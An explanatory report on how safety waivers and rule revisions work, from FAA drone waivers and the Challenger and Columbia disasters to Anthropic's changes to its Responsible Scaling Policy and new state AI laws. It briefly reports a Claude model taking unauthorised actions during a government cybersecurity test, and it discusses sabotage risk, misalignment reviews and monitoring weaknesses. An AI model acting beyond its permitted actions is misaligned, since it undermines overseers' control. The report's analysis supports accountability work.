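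Applicants for these waivers must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Most have relied on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions to others nearby. It works well for aircraft that broadcast, but gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters are not required to do so. Representatives of private pilots told the GAO that it would be safest to combine ADS-B with a second method, such as cameras, acoustic sensors or ground radar. Drone operators can find the extra equipment too heavy.

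In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to let qualified operators make these flights without a separate waiver for each case. It would require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, as the waivers do. Part 107 requires drones to yield to every other aircraft, but the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to the drone in some circumstances. This would not apply near airports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

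The proposal goes well beyond turning the waiver conditions into a general rule, because it would shift some of the responsibility for avoiding collisions from people who applied for waivers to people who never did. The waiver record shows what happened when drone operators were responsible for avoiding other aircraft, except where that duty was also waived. It provides little evidence about whether a glider pilot can see a small drone in time to avoid it, and the small Colorado test gives some reason for doubt.

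DroneXL (2026) describes the right-of-way change as the most contested part of the proposal and the reason the FAA missed a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026. The agency had reopened public comment on the subject in January. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. More than a thousand waivers were strong evidence that a rule was needed, but they had not settled what it should require.

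### Challenger's booster seals

The Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA's design rules required a backup for such a critical part. By the end of 1982 engineers had recognised that the second O-ring was not a reliable backup, because it might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. In March 1983 NASA waived the requirement and continued to fly the shuttle.

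The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, traced the O-ring erosion problem to the second shuttle flight. On that flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. Engineers eventually accepted some erosion because tests indicated that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. On a flight in spring 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The gas reached the backup ring and damaged that too.

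Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint, which meant that the shuttle could not fly until engineers had solved the problem or shown why it would not endanger the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint before each of the next six launches. Engineers believed that the ring had been badly seated and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch another badly seated ring.

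The test's pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, giving hot gas a path to them. Damage to the joints between booster segments became much more common after engineers raised the test pressure there. They relied on the test as a safeguard to justify further flights, but it may have been making the hazard worse.

The commission found that the two senior managers above the booster project did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Nobody raised the constraint before Challenger's last flight. Five days before the launch, the tracking system recorded the seal problem as closed. Mulloy told the commission that the staff who ran the system had closed it by mistake, after the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, asked for it to be closed. Challenger's leak came from one of the joints between booster segments, which used the same kind of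 paired rings as the nozzle joint. The commission concluded that NASA appeared to have waived launch constraints "at the expense of flight safety".

### Columbia and the unreviewed waivers

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle had 4,222 items in the most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 per cent, because it could not redesign or replace the parts. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

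The board considered this backlog a sign that NASA was not tracking changes in risk, but it did not trace the accident to any of the neglected waivers. A part may wear, a supplier may change a material, or new flight data may contradict the original analysis, but nobody will reconsider a standing waiver unless something prompts them to.

The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, but foam came off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which the board had usable images. Managers gradually came to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same area of the tank hit one of the boosters. Classifying the strike as an anomaly would have required more attention before the shuttle flew again. Managers chose not to do so, and gave engineers until after the next launch to study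 it.

A count of formal waivers would have revealed little about the foam, because managers dealt with it mainly through flight reviews and repairs. A repeated deviation can be most dangerous when people no longer see it as a deviation. NASA also had no test showing that the front edge of the wing could survive such an impact. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA would have learned more from a similar test before the accident than it did from dozens of safe landings.

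### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to accept the damaged seals. She found that the people who granted the waivers had followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers. She had first suspected that managers had knowingly broken the rules, and the waivers had seemed to support that suspicion. Vaughan called the process that misled the people at NASA the normalization of deviance.

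Each time Space Shuttle engineers saw a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring, they officially recognised that the risk had increased, reviewed the evidence, found an explanation and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed no erosion. Each decision looked like a small step from the one before, so nobody had to decide all at once that badly eroded seals were acceptable.

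The mechanism explains why careful engineers signed the paperwork for years, which recklessness among managers cannot explain. Something similar happened in Lexington, where one badly placed filling station sign was used to justify the next. The Columbia board thought the mechanism also applied to the foam strikes, and drew on Vaughan's work in its report.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's own managers overruled the engineers. Those engineers had not come to see the danger as normal. Perrow's objection is strong for that night, but it explains much less about the earlier years, when many of the same engineers had agreed that the boosters were safe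 to fly.

The main objection to using Vaughan's idea as a warning sign is that it also describes ordinary learning. The FAA began by treating night flight as dangerous, allowed it case by case, saw no reported accidents and came to accept it. People usually apply the word "deviance" once they know the outcome. If a drone had brought down an air ambulance in 2020, an inquiry could have described the 4,000 waivers as a textbook case of normalization.

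Accident inquiries make this problem worse because they start from disasters. When Columbia was lost on the shuttle's 113th mission, NASA had waivers on more than 3,000 critical items, and almost none of them had ever caused a disaster. An investigator who looks for repeated waivers behind an accident will often find them, since successful flights had them too. The two inquiries are good evidence about how a waiver process can fail, but they can't show how often repeated waivers lead to disaster.

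Vaughan's account is more useful if one also asks whether experience has matched the reasons for accepting the risk. The tests that justified flying with eroded O-rings had set an erosion limit of 0.095 inches, and in 1985 a ring exceeded it. The launch constraint shows that NASA noticed, but the programme found a new explanation and kept flying when it could have treated the result as evidence that it did not understand the joint.

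### Why the outcomes differed

The most important difference was that the shuttle's hazard had caused small failures long before the large one. NASA took the shuttle's survival of these failures as evidence of a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, objected that the O-rings were never meant to erode, so the damage was a warning that the design was not working. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch were also weak evidence of safety, because they could rule out only a failure rate above about 12 per cent.

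Drone flights are less likely to produce this kind of warning. A drone that drifts out of sight and lands in a field may leave no record, and the first reported collision with a helicopter could be fatal. The lack of warnings at the FAA was therefore less reassuring than it would have been at NASA, where engineers could inspect the hardware after nearly every flight.

NASA had much better data than the FAA. Crews recovered the boosters from the sea, and engineers measured the damage in thousandths of an inch, but the programme failed to put the data together. The Rogers Commission found damage to the O-rings on all four flights when the joints were at 63°F or colder, but on only three of 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. On the night before Challenger's launch, the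 discussion concentrated on flights with damage. Some of those had been warm, which hid the pattern. Challenger took off at about 36°F, far colder than any earlier launch.

The waiver conditions differed too. The FAA required lights and training, which plausibly made a collision less likely on every flight. The main addition to the shuttle's procedures was the stricter leak test, which could damage the putty. No waiver set a minimum temperature, although the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had produced some of the worst damage to the joints between segments.

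Expiry dates mattered less than they might seem to, because a short waiver forces people to decide more often but does not force them to look for new evidence when they do. The FAA's public list, *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, gives an expiry date for each waiver, and the 2021 rule ended all the night waivers together. The waivers on the shuttle's critical items could remain in place for a decade without review. The launch constraint waivers each lasted for only one flight, but Mulloy renewed them six times.

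The reviewers also had different interests. The FAA did not fly the drones and lost nothing by refusing an application. It refused most of those it decided. Mulloy was responsible for keeping the boosters ready for a demanding launch schedule, and he could both impose the constraint and waive it. The Columbia board found the same weakness 17 years later and recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, which alone could waive technical requirements.

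In both cases, most of the danger fell on people other than those who asked for the waivers. A drone pilot risks losing a drone, but a collision could kill the people in a helicopter. Before the FAA made night flight routine, however, it had to publish its reasons and take comments from groups that represented those people. Those comments changed the rule. The proposal required only a light visible at three miles. After helicopter, airline and crop-dusting groups pressed for clearer lighting standards, the FAA added that the light must flash. Challenger's crew had no comparable chance to question the seal waivers, which even the programme's senior managers had not heard about.

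## How AI developers have revised requirements they did not meet

No frontier AI developer appears to publish a log of deviation requests, whereas the FAA lists its drone waivers online and Boston's zoning board votes on its cases in public. Without such a log, outsiders cannot tell how often teams ask to be excused from a safety requirement, how often managers agree, or which requirements prompt the most requests. Developers do disclose some deviations after the fact, in changelogs, compliance reviews and risk reports.

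Most of the detailed record comes from Anthropic, partly because the company is more open. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Anthropic's disclosures are no evidence that it complies less than its rivals, because a company that discloses its lapses will look worse than one that keeps them private.

Anthropic receives some requests that would be worth counting, such as customers' requests for exemptions from its misuse filters. Since early 2026, it has also let staff make informal inquiries about possible violations of its safety policy. An inquiry made before a decision would be close to a deviation request. Anthropic does not appear to publish a count of the exemption requests or the inquiries.

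### Four missed requirements in 2024

In October 2024, a year after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It published the review alongside version 2.0 of the policy, which changed several of the requirements Anthropic had missed.

Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

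A three-day overrun is weak evidence for a three-month extension, since a deadline of 100 days would have covered it. Anthropic recorded a better reason in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was that the old schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. The company could have checked this by running a rushed evaluation and an unhurried one on the same model, but neither the review nor the changelog contains such a comparison.

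A drawback of the longer interval is that a new capability can go unnoticed for longer. If a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear at any time between evaluations, the average wait until the next evaluation rises from six weeks to three months. Version 2.0 also called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. The six-month limit therefore mattered mostly for improvements that Anthropic made to a model after its main training run.

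Anthropic's change to its autonomy tests looks more like a response to a miscalibrated requirement. The policy had named some placeholder tasks for testing model autonomy. Anthropic used updated tasks without first amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required it to do so. It believed the new tasks better measured the policy's benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic was in effect offering an equivalent safeguard, which could be judged against that benchmark. But it judged the substitute itself, although an outside evaluator could have run both sets of tasks on one model.

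Version 2.0 changed much more than was needed to fix the shortfall. It stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic thought predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new approach removed the board's approval, which would have been a check on Anthropic substituting more convenient tests.

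Some of the evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. They can make a large difference. For example, a model that succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its evaluations had seriously understated the models' abilities. But it did not argue that the techniques were unnecessary, and it began tracking such gaps systematically, so it had simply failed to meet a requirement it still considered sound.

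Version 2.0 loosened a related rule, which had set aside 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced it with a general duty to match the effort that adversaries would probably make. The new rule describes the purpose better, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a percentage.

The remaining shortfall was that Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer its original policy called for. The buffer was meant to leave room for a model to be scaled up about six times before it reached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and version 2.0 of the policy asked only for informal estimates.

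A requirement that nobody can meet may still be no stricter than its purpose demands. If a company cannot measure its safety buffer, the cautious response is to leave a larger one or test more often, but Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in the same revision. The buffer and the interval both protected against a model crossing a threshold between evaluations. The company gave a reasonable defence of each change but did not discuss their combined effect. Its best argument was that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, which made a sudden jump less likely. It accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

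Version 2.0 also relaxed requirements that Anthropic had not reported failing to meet, so a list of missed requirements would not have predicted these changes. The first version had treated a model's ability to replicate itself autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic made it a checkpoint for further evaluation instead, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had chosen, called for those safeguards. It also dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs. Anthropic based both changes on claims about risk, which is the right kind of reason for loosening a rule.

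### The insider footnote of May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of Anthropic safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The old footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee who decided to steal them.

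The company argued in the changelog that the danger from weapons misuse came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's restrictions, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights, which relatively few employees could have carried out. For the automation of AI research, it said the danger was mainly that a model would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

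These reasons are specific and address the harm to other people, so they pass tests that a complaint about cost would fail. The point about numbers is weaker than it looks, however, because one thief can give the weights to everyone. If 200 employees could steal them and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance of a theft would be about 2 per cent a year. Whether Anthropic could ignore a risk of that size depends on how likely a universal jailbreak was, and the company published no estimate of the chance of a theft or a jailbreak with the amendment.

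The timing invites the criticism that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it would soon have to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of version 3.0, thought that securing the weights against sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. He also recalled disagreement about whether the standard was meant to cover such employees. The amendment therefore resolved a real ambiguity, but in the way that allowed the company to proceed.

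Anthropic had made another change on 31 March, when it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That commitment would soon have required it to define the evaluations for ASL-4. The company argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new schedule may be more sensible, but two requirements had now changed within two months of the date they would have applied, which gives readers reason to ask for stronger evidence than an explanation in a changelog.

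### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced most of the policy and dropped the commitment.

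| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Implied commitment to pause | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Models able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to show how it had mitigated the risks | Threshold removed |
| Future safeguards | Conditions for proceeding | Public goals that do not bind the company |
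| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
| Reports on risk | Mainly about individual models | Covering all public models and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many readers believed. GovAI explains that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting the impression that its promise was binding.

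Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had implemented ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community.

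Every developer shares this hardship, so zoning lawyers would refer it to the legislature. But Anthropic could change only its own rules, and it did so before the hardship arrived. In its current policy, it writes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. A zoning applicant who pleaded a future hardship would lose, but a company revising its own rules has better reason to act early, because a change made during a crisis would be more rushed and look worse.

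Anthropic still recommends the old safeguards, or something like them, to the whole industry, and it did not argue that they were stricter than safety required. It argued that one company's compliance would not make the world safer, so it stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic therefore changed the requirement's purpose rather than correcting a miscalibration in the ordinary sense. Someone who accepts its account of the competition could still think that a developer should be responsible for the risk it creates.

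In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Unlike property owners facing a zoning change, those people had no right to notice, a hearing or a formal protest.

### The incentive not to find danger

Anthropic's other problem with the old policy was that it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. As GovAI describes it, such a declaration would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

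This pressure was more dangerous because when evidence is ambiguous, a developer can easily choose the conclusion that burdens it less. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

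On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this ability was increasingly difficult to rule out and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then removed the threshold for this ability. However, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it was doing much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

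A developer can fix such an incentive by reducing the penalty for an honest finding, or by letting someone else make the finding, much as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended for NASA's waivers. Anthropic reduced the penalty and continued to make the finding itself.

The new policy has a threshold for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

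Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months. In April it clarified that it meant doubling progress, not merely doubling its researchers' productivity, which is easier. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. It said it wanted to detect the start of a process in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Both changes made the threshold harder to cross than it was under one reading of the original text, so Anthropic could have made them to avoid crossing it.

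But in November Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress. This is limited evidence for the incentive argument. The company made a finding that could have been ruinous under the old policy, but its models had also improved, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks.

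The consequences were also modest. Under the current policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed it. A finding about future models does not clearly require a review.

### GovAI's assessment

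GovAI's two researchers disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not provoke the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

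They were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought a pause was likely. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and honoured it, kept it and used the competitor clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred that Anthropic drop it openly, because keeping the clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They also valued the new reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally, and its new promise to try to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is better and the company could adopt it at similar cost.

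Honesty was a good reason for Anthropic to withdraw a promise it did not intend to keep, but it did not require Anthropic to promise so little in its place. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Such promises would have put it at little disadvantage, even in a race. GovAI also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

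### Pausing without a commitment to pause

Anthropic has since paused more than once. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that emerged in late July. In one, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by a British government institute. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer.

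On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

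The six-week delay weakens the broadest form of the collective action argument. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted that delay alone. Meeting the old policy's highest security requirements might have meant stopping for years, so the argument is still a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause. It is a weaker reason for refusing to commit to any delay, and Anthropic could have committed to a limited one whenever it missed a security goal.

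A company that pauses voluntarily also chooses the standard it must meet and decides when it has met it. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its latest policy, so it had not turned the delay into a general rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but it proposes legislation to control the pace. According to Ortutay, this would include blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would hold Anthropic and its rivals to something close to the condition Anthropic had stopped imposing on itself.

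### The terms now in force

Under version 3.4, Anthropic discloses departures from its reported safeguards after they happen instead of approving them in advance. Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that a lasting change does not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. A series of temporary departures could therefore continue for a long time, as the shuttle's single-flight waivers did.

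The policy's most direct protection against routine evasion applies to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of goals that replaced many of the old requirements. Anthropic pledges to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it. Each risk report must also cover changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. The pledge is based on the right test, whether a revision has any reason besides the failure. But it covers only the goals, not the policy's own text, so it would not have applied to the longer evaluation interval in 2024 or the insider footnote in 2025.

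The board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, including those that an investigation did not support. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but the board only has to consult the Trust before approving a change to the policy.

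So far, developers have disclosed changes to their requirements more than failures to meet them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on amendments since the previous report, including the new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or significantly altered. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past Anthropic's weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic met that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

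The company had expressed only moderate confidence that it would meet this target, so the target was meaningful. Still, a company that sets its own goals can meet most of them by choosing easy ones.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have started to test Anthropic's account. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public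 version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic judged in 2024 that its four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. But if the main protection was that the models were weak, the absence of harm provides very little evidence about whether the missed requirements were needed, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

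The October review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much greater access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published this review, Anthropic announced its own finding about the research threshold.

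Greater access did not let the public see much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could speed up the race that the policy is meant to make safer. But readers must then trust METR's judgement about when Anthropic crossed a threshold that the company had revised in July.

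### Competitor clauses

Anthropic's current terms on competitors would raise its safeguards rather than lower them. If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary.

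Neither condition is likely to hold often. Leading developers are usually only months apart, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies. The terms also don't require a delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards. Anthropic no longer needs a clause that lets it relax its binding requirements in that case, because they are already lower.

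The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a more conventional competitor clause. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement would at least let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. But the more danger rivals create, the easier it becomes to argue that one more weakly protected model adds little. And a company that only has to be safer than the least careful developer can weaken its safeguards a great deal if that developer's are very weak.

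In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not set specific conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 made the comparison with other developers part of its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's model might no longer count as unique, and the requirements for it could become less strict without Meta invoking a clause, requesting a waiver or amending the framework.

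## What AI laws say about exceptions and changes to frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that depart from their own frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators and decides when to update the framework.

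SB 53 has no procedure for asking the state to waive a framework's requirements. A developer that skips an evaluation its framework requires commits a violation even if no harm follows. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The law does allow some flexibility about reporting, similar to zoning's special exceptions. Developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. The state may also let them follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it also violates California's law.

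### Changing a framework in California

Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite a requirement in its own framework that it finds inconvenient. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so the public may learn of it too late to object. A developer could weaken a requirement on 1 March, release a model under the weaker version on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would have to publish a report at release summarising the steps it took to fulfil its framework, but the law does not require that report to list recent amendments. By contrast, the model zoning act required 15 days' notice and a hearing before a city could change its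 code.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". The developer therefore makes the first decision about whether a change counts. Anthropic's 2025 amendment on insider theft appeared only in a footnote, but it meant the security standard no longer covered a whole class of thieves. Such a change should count as material, but a less open company might have called it a clarification.

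### When a quiet breach costs less than an open revision

A developer that wants to avoid a requirement can revise it without being fined, but the revision will be public. If the developer secretly breaks the requirement instead, it faces a fine only if the attorney general finds out.

The attorney general may well not find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $100,000. Suppose a developer has $500 million in annual revenue and earns 2 per cent of it from one product. If an evaluation delayed that product by a week, the developer would lose about $190,000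 in sales. The fine alone would not deter it from a single violation, although a long series of violations could cost much more.

Other parts of SB 53 make it riskier for a developer to breach its framework quietly. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that skips an evaluation and then reports that it followed its framework could face penalties for both. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. They can also report anonymously inside the company, which must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

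Developers can avoid both problems by promising very little. A company that commits to test every model within 90 days breaks the law if it misses the deadline, but a breach would be hard to prove if it had committed only to "timely" testing. Because the law holds developers to their own wording, those with precise frameworks run a greater risk of penalties than those with vague ones.

A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so dropping the pause commitment from the voluntary policy in February 2026 did not change the compliance framework. SB 53 still prohibits a developer from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

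### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law in many respects. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

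Because later violations carry a higher penalty, a developer that has already paid one has more reason to revise a requirement than to break it again. New York will also have a specialised regulator, which California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. That power might allow the office to define a material change or ask developers to report departures in a common format, depending on its scope.

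Illinois has gone further on verification. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, as Wilson Sonsini explains, and must report whether the developer substantially complied. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. It also sends both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

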